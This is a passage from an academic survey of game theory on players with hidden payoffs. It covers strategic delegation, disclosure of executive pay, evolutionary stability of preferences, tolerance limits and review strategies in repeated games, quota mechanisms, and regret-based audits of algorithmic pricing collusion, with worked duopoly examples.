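With complements, the theory predicted that principals would make their agents less aggressive, but most made them more aggressive. The agents already cooperated more than their contracts gave them reason to, so the principals had little need to encourage cooperation. Given how the agents actually responded, the best weight was 1.1, which is slightly aggressive. The benefit that Fershtman and Judd predict for owners under price competition did not appear.

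Both experiments suggest that delegation depends on whether the people in the second stage respond to incentives alone. Replacing them with computers tests this directly. In *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, Du, Ye and Heywood (2013) paired a profit-seeking owner with one who maximised public welfare. They found that owners put the predicted weight on sales only under some conditions, one of which was having a robot as manager.

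Delegation can also make agreement harder. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) note in *Bargaining Through Agents* that face-to-face bargaining is very efficient in the laboratory but often seems to break down in the real world. They suggest that this is partly because real negotiators are usually agents. When their participants bargained through agents instead of directly, inefficiency increased substantially. An agent built to concede less can lose its owner the whole deal when the other side has sent a similar agent.

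None of the delegation markets described here provides a comparison between visible and secret contracts, so they don't test whether visibility is essential. The best evidence on that question comes from a change in the law.

### Executive pay before and after disclosure

In 2006, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring listed companies to explain in detail how they set their top executives' pay, including the performance measures they used. Few companies had disclosed this before, and those that did often departed from their stated plans. The rule made contracts easier to see and harder to abandon quietly. The regulator wanted to inform investors, so it probably did not act because of competition between the firms.

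Bloomfield studied 866 firms from 2002 to 2009 and recorded whether each chief executive had any pay tied to a revenue target. If firms were delegating strategically, such pay should have spread after the rule took effect, mainly among firms large enough to influence their rivals, and only in industries where firms cut back when a rival expands. Bloomfield classified industries in three ways because it is hard to tell from accounts whether firms' actions are substitutes or complements.

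The results fit these predictions. In the industries with strategic substitutes, about 15% of firms had used revenue-based pay before the rule, and roughly another 10% adopted it in their first year of compliance. More than 15% of firms with above-median market shares adopted it, compared with less than 7% of the others. Bloomfield found no similar pattern in industries with strategic complements.

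The timing supports the link with disclosure. Companies whose financial year ended in late December had to comply in 2006, and most others a year later. Among influential firms in the industries with substitutes, revenue-based pay rose by 10 to 13 percentage points more in 2006 at companies that had to comply that year than at the rest. The later group caught up in 2007. Companies don't choose their year-ends at random, but an alternative explanation would have to account for both the 2006 rise and the 2007 catch-up.

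Owners might also have had ordinary reasons to reward revenue, such as more volatile costs, so Bloomfield checked whether other features of pay changed at the same time. He found no similar shift in the use of earnings and cash-flow targets or in the share of pay at risk. If the general problems of motivating executives had changed, at least one of these would probably have changed too.

The evidence on how firms then behaved is suggestive but weaker. Adopting revenue-based pay was associated with a 5% increase in a firm's production costs, relative to its assets, whether or not rivals could see the contract. Rivals' revenue-based pay was associated with lower production only when it was disclosed and only in industries with substitutes. Under those conditions, a one-standard-deviation increase in rivals' use of such pay accompanied a 2.6% fall in a firm's production costs. This is the reaction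 the theory requires, but the comparison could not rule out shocks to a whole industry in a particular year, such as a slump that coincided with new revenue targets, which could have produced the same figures.

The published version, *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield 2021), finds that the change in pay coincided with higher spending on production and lower profit margins. The bonus game predicts the same pattern when both owners can show their contracts. In that case, each owner has a reason to reward sales, and their profits fall from 0.09375 to 0.0868.

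However, the model predicts that every owner in such an industry will distort its manager's pay, but most firms in the data did not use revenue targets even after the rule. Bloomfield could observe whether a contract included a revenue target but not how much weight it carried, so the data can't show whether the distortions were of the predicted size. The data also leave the price-setting half of the theory largely untested. Potters and Yang point out that Bloomfield had no reliable data on whether owners in those industries reward executives for competing less aggressively, and in their own experiment most principals did the opposite.

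## Whether objectives that differ from real payoffs survive selection

Owners who pay a sales bonus choose their managers' objectives. Objectives can also spread without anyone choosing them, because successful firms grow and others copy their habits, or children take on their parents' tastes. A player then acts on its private payoff, v, but whether it multiplies depends on its real payoff, such as money or surviving offspring. In the duopoly, the real payoff here is market profit, u, and the bonus represents a taste for output that brings in no money.

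Selection should eliminate such a taste in the long run if a player's results depend only on its own choices. In that case, as Alger and Weibull (2018) point out in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, anyone who acts differently from a payoff maximiser earns less and is selected against. Alchian (1950) and Friedman (1953) similarly defended the assumption of profit maximisation by arguing that firms that pursue anything else will go out of business. In a game, however, an objective can also change what the other players do, so the argument may not hold.

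In 1992, Güth and Yaari proposed a way to study this. Alger and Weibull quote their description of "an evolutionary process where preferences are determined as evolutionarily stable". The method, now known as the *indirect evolutionary approach*, has three steps:

1. Each player inherits an objective, which need not match its real payoff.
2. Players meet and play an equilibrium based on their objectives and on what they know about each other's.
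3. Objectives that bring higher real payoffs become more common.

An objective is *evolutionarily stable* if, once everyone has it, a few newcomers with any other objective would earn less. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (1995), Güth applied the method to retaliation. Retaliating cannot undo the original harm, but players with an incentive to retaliate can still be more successful than players without one.

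### Why a small visible distortion pays

*What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002) models a player's perceived payoff as its real payoff plus a *disposition*, such as altruism, spite, overconfidence or concern for status. The disposition corresponds to the hidden part h. A number τ measures its strength, and at τ = 0 the player maximises its real payoff.

Suppose that players see each other's objectives and play the resulting Nash equilibrium. If player 1's τ moves slightly away from zero, its real payoff changes at the rate

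du1/dτ = (∂u1/∂a1)·(da1/dτ) + (∂u1/∂a2)·(da2/dτ)

where a1 and a2 are the two players' actions. The first term is the effect of player 1's own change of action. It is zero, because player 1 starts at the peak of its real payoff, where small movements make almost no difference. The second term is the effect of the opponent's reaction. Player 1's payoff is not normally at a peak with respect to the opponent's action, so this term is usually not zero.

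In the duopoly, if firm 1 has a visible taste for output worth s per unit, its output rises by 3s/8 and firm 2's falls by s/8, just as with an owner's visible bonus. Moving away from its profit-maximizing output costs firm 1 27s²/128, while the rival's cut is worth s/32 + 3s²/64 to it. If s is 0.01, the cost is 0.00002 and the benefit is 0.00032. Halving s divides the cost by four but the benefit only by about two, so a small enough taste for output always raises firm 1's profit.

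A small distaste for output would do the opposite and reduce profit. Heifetz and colleagues therefore claim only that, for almost every smooth game and almost every kind of disposition, some positive or negative strength of it raises the player's real payoff. The exceptions include games in which one player's action doesn't affect the other's payoff, and hidden parts of an objective that change nobody's behaviour, such as a flat fee.

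A population therefore can't settle on maximising real payoffs. If nearly everyone did so, players with a slight disposition of the right sign would earn more and multiply. Heifetz and colleagues prove this for any sufficiently smooth process in which more successful types grow faster. The general theorem doesn't establish what the population does instead, but they work it out for a linear example that includes the duopoly. With the duopoly's numbers, every firm ends up with a taste for output worth 1/11 per unit. This equals the bonus both owners chose in the delegation game, and each firm's profit is again reduced to 0.0868.

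Under price competition, the same process leads firms to prefer high prices and raises their profits, as the owners' charges did. Selection depends on how a firm does compared with others in its population, so average profit can rise or fall.

The strength of a disposition matters as well as its sign. In an example from *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023), two people fish in the same lake. A person whose effort is x gets (10 − y/2)x − x² when the other's effort is y. If both maximise their own results, each chooses an effort of 4 and gets 16. A spiteful newcomer, who maximises their own result minus half of the other's, chooses 4.52, and the other cuts back to 3.87. The newcomer then gets 16.02 and the other gets 14.98, so spite can spread.

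But two people this spiteful get only 14.81 each when they meet, less than an ordinary person gets against one of them. If these were the only two types, spite would stop spreading at about 13% of the population. Milder spite can spread to the whole population. A formula by Possajennikov gives 1/5 as the only stable weight in this game. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, starts from that formula.

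### Allowing every possible objective

The calculus argument works only when actions can change by small amounts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a slight taste for silence has no effect, because the suspect still informs. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) uses a different method for symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions. It allows every possible objective, and each player observes the opponent's objective with probability p. A player who doesn't observe it knows only how common each objective is.

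They look for a stable *configuration*, which consists of the objectives present in the population, their shares and an equilibrium that specifies how each type plays. In a stable configuration, all the objectives present earn the same average real payoff. If a few newcomers with any other objective arrive, the incumbents behave as before, or almost so, and earn at least as much as the newcomers. Newcomers who do equally well may stay. Since different objectives can lead to the same behaviour, the theory predicts behaviour better than objectives.

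If players always observe objectives (p = 1), a stable outcome must be *efficient*, meaning that no other strategy would give a higher real payoff if both players used it. The proof uses what Robson (1990) called the *secret handshake*. Suppose everyone in a population informs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and gets 1. A few newcomers are indifferent among all outcomes, so any action is a best response for them. They can inform against the incumbents, also getting 1, and keep quiet with one another, getting 2. Their average is then slightly above 1, so universal informing is not stable.

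Universal silence can be stable when objectives are visible. Suppose everyone is indifferent between the two actions if the partner is certain to keep quiet, but prefers to inform if there is any chance that the partner will inform. These players can keep quiet with one another. If a newcomer ever informs against them, they inform in return, and the newcomer gets at most 1, instead of the 2 that each incumbent gets with another incumbent.

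If players never observe objectives (p = 0), this protection disappears. A newcomer who maximises its real payoff informs against silent partners and gets 3. Only Nash equilibria of the real game can be stable, because in any other outcome some newcomer could profit by playing a better response. *Strict* equilibria, in which each player's action is its only best response, are stable. The stag hunt has two: both players hunt stag and get 4 each, or both hunt hare and get 3 each.

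| What everyone does | Objectives visible | Objectives hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: inform | Not stable | Stable |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: keep quiet | Can be stable | Not stable |
| Stag hunt: hunt hare | Not stable | Stable |
| Stag hunt: hunt stag | Stable | Stable |

These results differ from those in the duopoly, where selection with visible objectives led to inefficiently high output, because Heifetz and colleagues' example allows only tastes for more or less output. If every objective were allowed, a newcomer could produce 3/11 against the incumbents and 1/5 with its own kind, earning 0.0868 and 0.1 respectively. The same handshake would then destabilize the population with the 1/11 taste.

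### When players rarely see objectives

Even a small chance of seeing objectives can destabilise an inefficient strict equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player sees the partner's objective with a small probability p, independently of whether the partner sees theirs. Newcomers keep quiet if they recognise one of their own kind and otherwise inform. Keeping quiet lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, whatever the partner does, so two newcomers who meet get 1 + p each on average. When a newcomer meets an incumbent, both inform and get 1. Newcomers therefore do better than incumbents for any p above zero.

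Universal silence isn't stable either when p is below 1/2. A newcomer who always informs gets 3 from partners who don't see its objective and 1 from those who do, and the average, 3 − 2p, is then more than 2. So when p is between 0 and 1/2, neither universal informing nor universal silence is stable.

The stag hunt is different because a hunter who chooses stag alone gets nothing and doesn't help the other. Suppose newcomers hunt stag only when they recognise each other, and each independently recognises the other with probability p. Their average payoff when they meet is then 3 − 3p + 4p², which is above 3 only if p is above 3/4. A small chance of recognition can therefore upset an equilibrium in this way only if a one-sided attempt at cooperation raises the pair's total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma such an attempt raises the total from 2 to 3, but in the stag hunt it lowers the total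 from 6 to 3.

Recognition must also be accurate. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if the signal about the other player's objective is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable, however often players receive it. Suppose that a mistaken reading in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows the objective of a random member of the population. Newcomers then sometimes keep quiet with an incumbent who informs. While newcomers are rare, these losses outweigh their gains from keeping quiet with each other unless more than half of all readings are correct.

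Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, extend the theory to players with fixed roles, such as buyers and sellers, who come from separate populations. The main results still hold, so stable outcomes must be efficient when objectives are visible and must be Nash equilibria when they are hidden. They also give a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable for every positive p. With two populations, a strict equilibrium is stable at any p if no other outcome would make one side better off without hurting the other. With three or more, even such an equilibrium can be unstable when objectives are visible, because newcomers in several populations can change their behaviour together and make up a loss in one match with a gain in another.

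### Who can afford to be a fake

The most common objection to this work is about the visibility of players' objectives. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, argues that a player would do best to imitate the outward signs of a useful objective while maximising its real payoff. If such imitators can arise, the results may no longer hold.

In the duopoly, when every firm has the 1/11 taste for output, each produces 3/11 and earns 0.0868. A firm that appears to have this taste but maximises profit produces 8/33 against the same rival and earns 0.0882, so imitators would spread. Rivals would eventually stop responding to signs of the taste, which would then only lower the profit of firms that have it. Output would return to 1/4, as it does with secret contracts between owners and managers.

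A firm with an unseen taste worth s per unit earns only s²/6 less than a profit maximiser. If s is 0.01, the loss is less than 0.02% of its profit, so an unseen distortion of this size could easily persist for a long time.

Heifetz and colleagues consider three ways in which visibility might be imperfect:

- **Players see objectives only some of the time.** If firms in the duopoly see each other's objectives in half of their encounters, the taste for output settles at 0.046 per unit instead of 0.091. It disappears completely only if they never see them.
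- **Players see objectives with some error.** Dispositions survive here too, but the proof requires a fixed limit on the size of the error, so that players can sometimes be sure that an opponent has a disposition.
- **Players can fake their objectives at a cost.** Suppose the cost in the duopoly is one sixth of the square of the difference between the real taste and the displayed one. Firms then end up with a taste of 0.046 but display one of 0.092.

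The case that faking carries a penalty rests on examples such as blushing after a lie, which Frank discussed in the 1980s. Someone who could control such automatic reactions might deceive others more easily but react more slowly to danger. This makes the penalty plausible for emotions, but less plausible for a firm's taste for output. The results also come from one linear example, because games with imperfect information often have too many equilibria for a general theorem.

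In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), the visible commitment comes from the AI system a person adopts rather than from the person. A moral system can be valuable to its user as a commitment because others can observe it. The moral system's share of the population changes as people's own preferences evolve.

Other replies to Samuelson drop the assumption that players correctly predict each other's behaviour. In Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, objectives are completely hidden and players learn only from what happens in their own games. Two players take turns to stop or continue:

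| When the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| The first player stops at once | 1 | 0 |
| The second player stops | 0 | 2 |
| The first player stops at the second opportunity | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody stops | 2 | 4 |

Altruists, who maximise the joint total, always continue. Selfish players expect others to stop, so they stop at the first opportunity. A selfish first player therefore never finds out how many second players would have continued. If a share q of the population is altruistic and everyone is equally likely to take either role, altruists average 3q and selfish players average 1/2 + q, so the altruists' share grows once it exceeds a quarter. This result depends on selfish players never experimenting, since a few trials in the first role would show them that continuing can earn them more.

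*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) applies the indirect approach to players who interpret their experience through a wrong model of the world. A belief that never changes has the same effect as a different objective, as with the accountants who misread the subsidy rule. But if the model allows learning, the player's effective objective changes with experience, which can help players who face several situations.

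### Meeting one's own kind

Hidden objectives can also survive if players tend to meet others like themselves. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this tendency with an *index of assortativity*, which is the probability of meeting a type if you belong to it minus the probability if you don't, when one of the two types is very rare. The index is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type. It is 1/2 for siblings who each inherit their behaviour from one randomly chosen parent, if the parents did not choose each other for their behaviour.

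Alger and Weibull find that the stable objective is a weighted average of the player's own real payoff and the payoff the player would get if everyone acted as the player does. They compare the second, moral goal to Kant's categorical imperative. The weight on the moral goal equals the index of assortativity.

With an index of k, each firm in the duopoly would produce 1/(4 + k). At k = 0 this is the usual 1/4. At k = 1/2 each firm produces 2/9 and earns 0.0988, and at k = 1 each produces 1/5 and earns 0.1, the most that two equal firms can earn. Firms don't need to observe each other's objectives for this to happen. When k is 1/2, a rare newcomer that produces more than 2/9 would meet its own kind half the time, and would lose more from those rivals' extra output than it gained against the other firms.

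That model takes the index as given, whereas *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023, revised August 2026) lets players choose their partners. Players who maximise only the pair's total payoff can do badly, because they may accept too small a share of it. When objectives are visible, one successful type puts efficiency first and its own payoff second. Players of this type can leave an unfair partner, find someone of their own type and share the highest total payoff equally.

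When objectives are hidden, this type can lose its advantage, because a new partner might be an impostor. A type that cares only about matches with its own kind, and maximises the total payoff within them, still does at least as well as any competitor. Since it gets nothing it values from other types, the risk of meeting an impostor doesn't stop it from leaving a bad match. Players see public labels rather than objectives, and in every stable outcome they pair up with others who have the same label. These results assume that players know how common each type is under each label and can find new partners freely, which are strong assumptions for a large market.

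Wang and Wu also report recent work on objectives that depend on the partner's type. Avataneo (2026) finds that selection favours treating all partners alike when people are unlikely to meet the same partner again, and treating some partners differently when repeated meetings are likely.

### Fixed habits and the cost of thinking

A visible objective benefits a player only if the other player responds to it. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add players who always take the same action, whatever their rival's objective. Once such players are possible, no type is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. For example, in a population with the stable taste of 1/11, a firm that always produces 3/11 earns as much as the others.

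A tiny penalty for working out a best response breaks this tie. The firm that always produces 3/11 now does slightly better and spreads. But when most rivals have fixed outputs, a firm gains by producing less than 3/11. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, the only stable type in a single game is the one that always plays the equilibrium of the real game, which here means producing 1/4. The penalty also makes the secret handshake fail, because newcomers who use it are penalised for their more complicated behaviour in every encounter but benefit only when they meet each other.

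The result can change if players face several games and incur a penalty for each separate habit. One general objective, such as mild altruism, may then carry a smaller penalty than a different fixed action for every game. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten players in two games. In one, effort by one player raised the return to the other's effort, and in the second, it usually lowered that return. Altruistic or spiteful players took over when the penalty for separate habits was large enough. When one of the games was extremely rare, a single fixed action won instead.

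The simulations show that such objectives can survive, but not that they are likely to. The researchers set the cost of each habit at roughly the lowest level that made players with a general objective win almost every time. That cost was 100 to 200 times the cost of working out best responses, a ratio they admit may look unrealistic. They argue that learning and recognising a separate habit for each situation is a recurring cost, whereas a general ability to reason is mainly a start-up cost, but they had no measurements of either.

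## Setting limits and penalties in repeated play

A firm that deals with the same rival for years may want to keep trading even if it accepts that the rival has some hidden payoffs. Ahuja proposes that players agree beforehand on a *tolerance limit*, the most public deviation they will allow, and stop playing once someone exceeds it. The limit can apply to the number of deviations or to their average size.

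### Counting deviations and averaging regret

The first kind of limit defines a *(τ, δ)-Honesty Equilibrium*. Over τ rounds, any player with a secret chooses its private best response, and at most δ of the outcomes fail to be equilibria of the public game. The players keep a running count:

1. After each round, they check whether any player has public regret.
2. If so, they add 1 to the count.
3. If the count is above the agreed limit, they stop playing.

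In the duopoly, a round with outputs of 5/12 and 1/4 adds 1, and a round in which both firms produce 1/4 adds nothing.

Ahuja's formal definition is stricter than this, because it requires each outcome to be every player's one-sided profile at once. When only firm 1 has the bonus, firm 2's one-sided profile is still (1/4, 1/4). The outcome (5/12, 1/4) therefore doesn't qualify, and the definition excludes the deviations it is supposed to count.

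The second kind of limit is the ceiling μ0 on average public regret. After each round, the players average each player's regret over all rounds so far and compare the largest average with μ0.

A ceiling on average regret becomes less strict as play continues. If the ceiling is 0.01, a deviation by firm 1 in the first round brings its average regret to 0.042 and ends the game. The same deviation in the fifth round brings the average to 0.008. After 1,000 honest rounds, firm 1 could deviate 315 times in a row without reaching the ceiling.

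### An allowance becomes a quota

Both definitions describe a run of play, whether or not the players would choose it. A player facing a limit of 10 can deviate ten times without consequence, so the limit works as a quota. Each deviation gives firm 1 a private gain of 1/24 and reduces firm 2's profit by the same amount. Ten deviations give firm 1 about 0.417, roughly what it earns in four and a half rounds in the open market.

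The count also covers all the players together. If the hidden market is in contact with firm 1 first, firm 1 can use up the whole allowance, and a firm that holds back only leaves more for its rival. If the hidden market is in contact with one firm or the other in half the rounds, and both firms always take advantage of it, they will pass a limit of 10 in round 22, on average. Any fixed limit will eventually end a game that otherwise has no last round.

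The threat to stop may not be credible either. Suppose firm 1 deviates in a quarter of the rounds and firm 2 never does. Firm 2 still averages 0.083 per round, but would earn nothing if it stopped and had no other market. When the eleventh deviation comes, firm 2 would rather keep playing than stop as agreed, and firm 1 can predict this.

### How large a penalty must be

Suppose instead that the threat is credible, perhaps because a regulator would close the market. Whether the threat deters firm 1 depends on how much it values later rounds. Let β be firm 1's *discount factor*, so that a payoff in the next round is worth β times the same payoff now.

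If the bonus arises only once, firm 1 can gain 1/24 by deviating. If discovery is certain and ends the game at a payoff of zero, it loses 3/32 in every later round, which is worth β/(1 − β) times 3/32 today. Firm 1 stays honest if

(3/32)·β/(1 − β) ≥ 1/24

This holds when β is at least 4/13, or about 0.31. If firm 1 had the bonus in every round, it would have more to lose by ending the game, and the threshold would fall to 4/25. If the chance of discovery is only ρ, the threshold for the one-time bonus becomes 4/(4 + 9ρ), which is 0.82 when ρ is one tenth.

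A threat to return to the ordinary equilibrium, where each firm produces 1/4, is more credible because each firm is then doing its best against the other. But it punishes firms only if they have a better arrangement to lose, such as producing 1/5 each and earning 0.1. Returning to 1/4 would then cost each firm 0.00625 per round. If its rival produces 1/5, a firm with the one-time bonus would gain 0.082 by producing 13/30. It needs a discount factor of at least 0.93 to resist this, so the more credible penalty works only for much more patient firms.

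A fine does not depend on patience. If firm 1 pays F with probability ρ when it deviates, honesty requires

ρF ≥ 1/24

If detection is certain, a fine of 1/24 is enough. If the probability of detection, ρ, is 1/4, the fine must be at least 1/6, which is more than firm 1 earns in the open market in a round. The minimum fine exceeds those earnings whenever ρ is below 4/9, so a firm with no savings may be unable to pay it.

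### Reviews that enforce themselves

A limit is part of an equilibrium if nobody gains by breaking it or failing to enforce it. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) constructs such limits for a principal who employs an agent. The principal can't see the agent's effort, only whether each round ends in success or failure. In a single round, the agent works only if success brings a higher reward than failure. Both would be better off if the agent worked harder for a steady wage, but an agent on a steady wage has no reason to work.

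In a *review strategy*, the principal pays the steady wage for R rounds, whatever happens, and then counts the successes. If the agreed effort succeeds with probability a, the agent passes with at least aR − B successes, where B is a margin of error. After a pass, a new review begins. After a failed review, both sides play the single-round equilibrium for M rounds before beginning a new one.

Suppose a review lasts 100 rounds, the agreed effort succeeds 80% of the time, and the margin is 10 successes. The agent then needs at least 70 successes to pass. An honest agent averages 80 with a standard deviation of 4, so it fails the review less than 1% of the time.

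Radner lets the margin grow faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R. If the margin is proportional to R^(3/4), a review of 10,000 rounds has a margin of 316. The standard deviation has risen only to 40, so an honest agent almost never fails. But the margin has shrunk from 10% of the rounds to about 3%, which leaves less room for slacking.

The penalty is credible because it is an equilibrium of the single-round game. The principal may also be tempted to break the agreement by ending the review early if the agent has had a lucky start and can safely relax. The agent deters this by threatening to maximize only its current-round payoff for a long time afterwards. Radner proves that if both sides are patient enough, such strategies form an equilibrium with payoffs arbitrarily close to those of the efficient arrangement. *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent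 Relationship* (Radner 1981) studies a finite number of rounds, and cooperation there is only an ε-equilibrium, meaning the players may still have a small incentive to deviate.

The agent still treats the margin as a quota. It has no reason to work for the rest of the review once it has enough successes to pass or has fallen too far behind. Radner suggested sharing the proceeds of extra successes with the agent and making the penalty longer for a larger shortfall. These changes seem to help, but Radner did not know whether they would make the arrangement as efficient as possible at a given discount factor.

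The proof also relies on chance events being drawn independently in each round. It would not generally work if the agent learned something at the start that affected payoffs throughout. A review therefore suits a contract that comes and goes at random better than a permanent one.

### Saving deviations for when they matter

A quota can do more than limit the damage. Suppose the hidden buyer's rate per unit, b, varies. By responding to it, firm 1 gains b²/6, while firm 2 loses b/12. Their combined payoff rises if b is 1 (a gain of 1/6 against a loss of 1/12) but falls if b is 1/4 (a gain of 1/96 against a loss of 1/48).

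The firms would therefore like to permit deviations only for the large bonus. But neither can see the other's contract, and a firm with the small bonus would always claim to have the large one. Suppose each firm has the large bonus in one eighth of all rounds and the small one in another eighth. The firms can then allow each other to deviate in one eighth of the rounds. Each firm will save its deviations for the large bonus, without having to prove which bonus it has.

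Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) turn this idea into a general method in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. For example, two voters have to choose between a and b on many separate issues. On each issue, a voter may prefer a or b, either strongly or weakly, and all four cases are equally likely. If the voters faced only one issue and disagreed, each would claim to care a lot. With many issues, the rules can require each voter to report each of the four cases on a quarter of the issues. A voter who exaggerates on one issue must then understate on another, and so does best to be as truthful as the quota allows.

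Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of linked decisions grows, every equilibrium gives the players payoffs close to those they would get if everyone were honest. The result requires the intended rule to be efficient, meaning that no other rule would give some player a higher expected payoff without lowering another's. Otherwise, players might gain by swapping reports between decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein credit Townsend with an early case, in which a person sharing risk with a partner could claim a bad year only a limited number of times.

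The quota must match how often the hidden payoffs occur. Even a quota that is right on average will usually differ from the actual count by chance. If the hidden market visits firm 1 in a quarter of rounds on average, the number of visits in 100 rounds typically differs from 25 by three or four. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, calculate the effect of such mismatches using the example of a regulator who limits how often a doctor may prescribe opioids. With 100 patients and a particular quota, the expected number who get the wrong medication is at most five. If the doctor has many patients and the quota is one percentage point too low, fewer than 2% get the wrong medication. The error can be larger than the mismatch because one forced lie may lead to others.

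Ball and Kattwinkel also prove that no scheme for linking decisions can get them right for every frequency of types within a range, however narrow the range. Among all such schemes, quotas offer the best guarantee against a wrong estimate of that frequency. The need for an estimate is a serious problem for Ahuja's framework, where private payoffs may change arbitrarily from round to round, because the players have no frequency on which to base a quota.

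If players do know the frequencies, they need not observe each other's payoffs. *Submitting to Authority* (Wernerfelt, 2025) applies this to workers who agree to follow orders they don't yet know in return for a constant hourly wage. The two sides can sustain a quota through their continuing relationship and so avoid carrying out inefficient orders. The allowance can also depend on past behaviour. In *Repeated Delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2018), an agent wants to adopt every project, and the principal rewards restraint now by tolerating some bad projects later. The principal can't commit to rewarding the agent indefinitely, so unlike a fixed limit of 10, this tolerance has to be worth granting when the time comes.

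### False alarms from mixed play

Every method based on counting deviations needs a reliable test for them. Ahuja's round-by-round test fails when honest players choose at random. In Matching Pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, the loser of each round has a regret of 2. An honest player loses half the rounds, so its average regret is 1. One player has regret in every round, so the count passes a limit of 10 in round 11 even when both players are honest.

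A better test compares a player's total payoff with what it would have earned by using the best single action in every round. In Matching Pennies, an honest player's total averages zero. Repeating one action would have earned more than zero only if the opponent happened to show one side more often than the other. The average regret per round is about 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of rounds. It is 0.08 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 10,000, so the false alarm shrinks as more rounds are played.

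This test can miss a real deviation, however. Suppose firm 2 alternates between producing nothing and producing 1/2, and firm 1 knows the pattern. Firm 1's public best responses are 1/3 and 1/6, but with a secret bonus of 1/4 per unit it produces 5/12 and 1/4 instead. The best fixed output, 1/4 in every round, would have earned the same market profit. Firm 1 therefore appears to have no regret, although it earns 1/96 less per round than its public best responses would.

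*Calibrated regret* detects this. It measures, for each action a player used, how much the player would have gained by replacing that action with another every time. Firm 1 could have replaced 5/12 with 1/3 and 1/4 with 1/6. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that regulators use calibrated regret to audit sellers that set prices by algorithm. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) strengthens the case by constructing a market in which one seller manipulates another into charging more than the equilibrium price for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more as a result, and both would pass a test based on the best single price.

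An auditor who sees how much a seller sold at the posted price doesn't know how much it would have sold at other prices. The earlier method solves this by requiring the seller to try every price with some probability. The refined method drops this requirement and calculates the highest regret consistent with the data, and the seller passes if that regret is low.

Neither audit requires the regulator to know a seller's exact costs. A seller passes if its regret is low for at least one cost within an accepted range, so it can charge too much and still pass by acting as if its costs were higher than they are. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, sellers with excessive prices showed high regret when the range was narrow and close to the true cost, but low regret when the range extended far above that cost. An auditor would likewise find no regret for firm 1 in the duopoly if the range included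 a unit cost 1/2 below the true one, because the firm's bonus acts like a cost cut of that size.

### When players observe actions with noise

So far, firm 2 could work out firm 1's output from the price. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members see only a price that also depends on random demand. To deter cheating, the members must respond to low prices with a penalty, so price wars break out when demand happens to be low, even if nobody has cheated.

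Penalties for bad luck also weaken deterrence, because a firm may have to pay whether it cheats or not. If an honest firm pays the fine with probability α, the condition for honesty becomes

(ρ − α)F ≥ 1/24

Suppose the duopoly price includes a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average price is 1/2 under honest play and 1/3 when firm 1 deviates. No one can tell from the price alone which firm produced more, so both firms pay a fine to an outsider whenever the price falls below 5/12, halfway between the two averages. This happens in 80% of rounds with a deviation and 20% of honest rounds. The fine must be at least 0.07 to deter deviation. At that minimum, each honest firm loses an average of 0.014 per round to mistaken fines, or 15% of its profit.

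Pooling several rounds makes the test more accurate. If the firms apply the same cut-off to the average price over ten rounds, honest firms fall below it only 0.4% of the time. But a single deviation barely moves the average and raises the chance of a fine by only 1.3 percentage points, so the fine must be about 3.1, or 33 rounds of market profit. Mistaken fines now cost each honest firm only 1.4% of its profit, but each firm must be able to pay the full fine on the rare occasions when it is due. The firms must also not see the prices until the ten rounds are over. Otherwise, a firm that saw nine high prices could deviate safely in the tenth.

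Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, ask how much patient players can gain by pooling rounds and hiding the results until a review. They find that the gain is small if the evidence can distinguish one player's deviations from another's. With finitely many actions, the loss from imperfect monitoring shrinks roughly in proportion to √(1 − β) as players become more patient, where β is the discount factor. Hiding the results can reduce the loss further by at most a factor proportional to √(−log(1 − β)). When β rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, √(1 − β) falls from 0.1 to 0.01, while √(−log(1 − β)) rises only from 2.1 to 3.0. Pooling makes the evidence more accurate, but it also requires larger penalties, which offset most of the benefit.

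Players can do well without pooling when they can transfer payoffs instead of destroying them. If a firm that appeared to deviate paid its fine to the other firm, two equally honest firms would on average receive as much in mistaken fines as they paid. But in the duopoly, extra output from either firm lowers the price by the same amount, so the firms can't tell who should pay whom. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that earlier studies of such cases found much larger gains from hiding the results.

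In other games, a public signal with only two values, good and bad, can be enough to support efficient sharing. Van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2013), in *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring*, show this under certain conditions for players who interfere with one another so much that they do best to take turns. They also calculate how patient the players must be, whereas general theorems often assume that players are as patient as necessary. The duopoly doesn't meet their conditions. A firm alone in the market would produce 1/3 and earn 0.167, so taking turns would give each firm an average of 0.083, less than the 0.1 each earns when both produce 1/5.

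## Inferring hidden objectives from observed behaviour

Firm 2 can count firm 1's deviations without knowing why firm 1 deviates. To find the reason, firm 2 has to work backwards from firm 1's choice to payoffs under which that choice would have been best.

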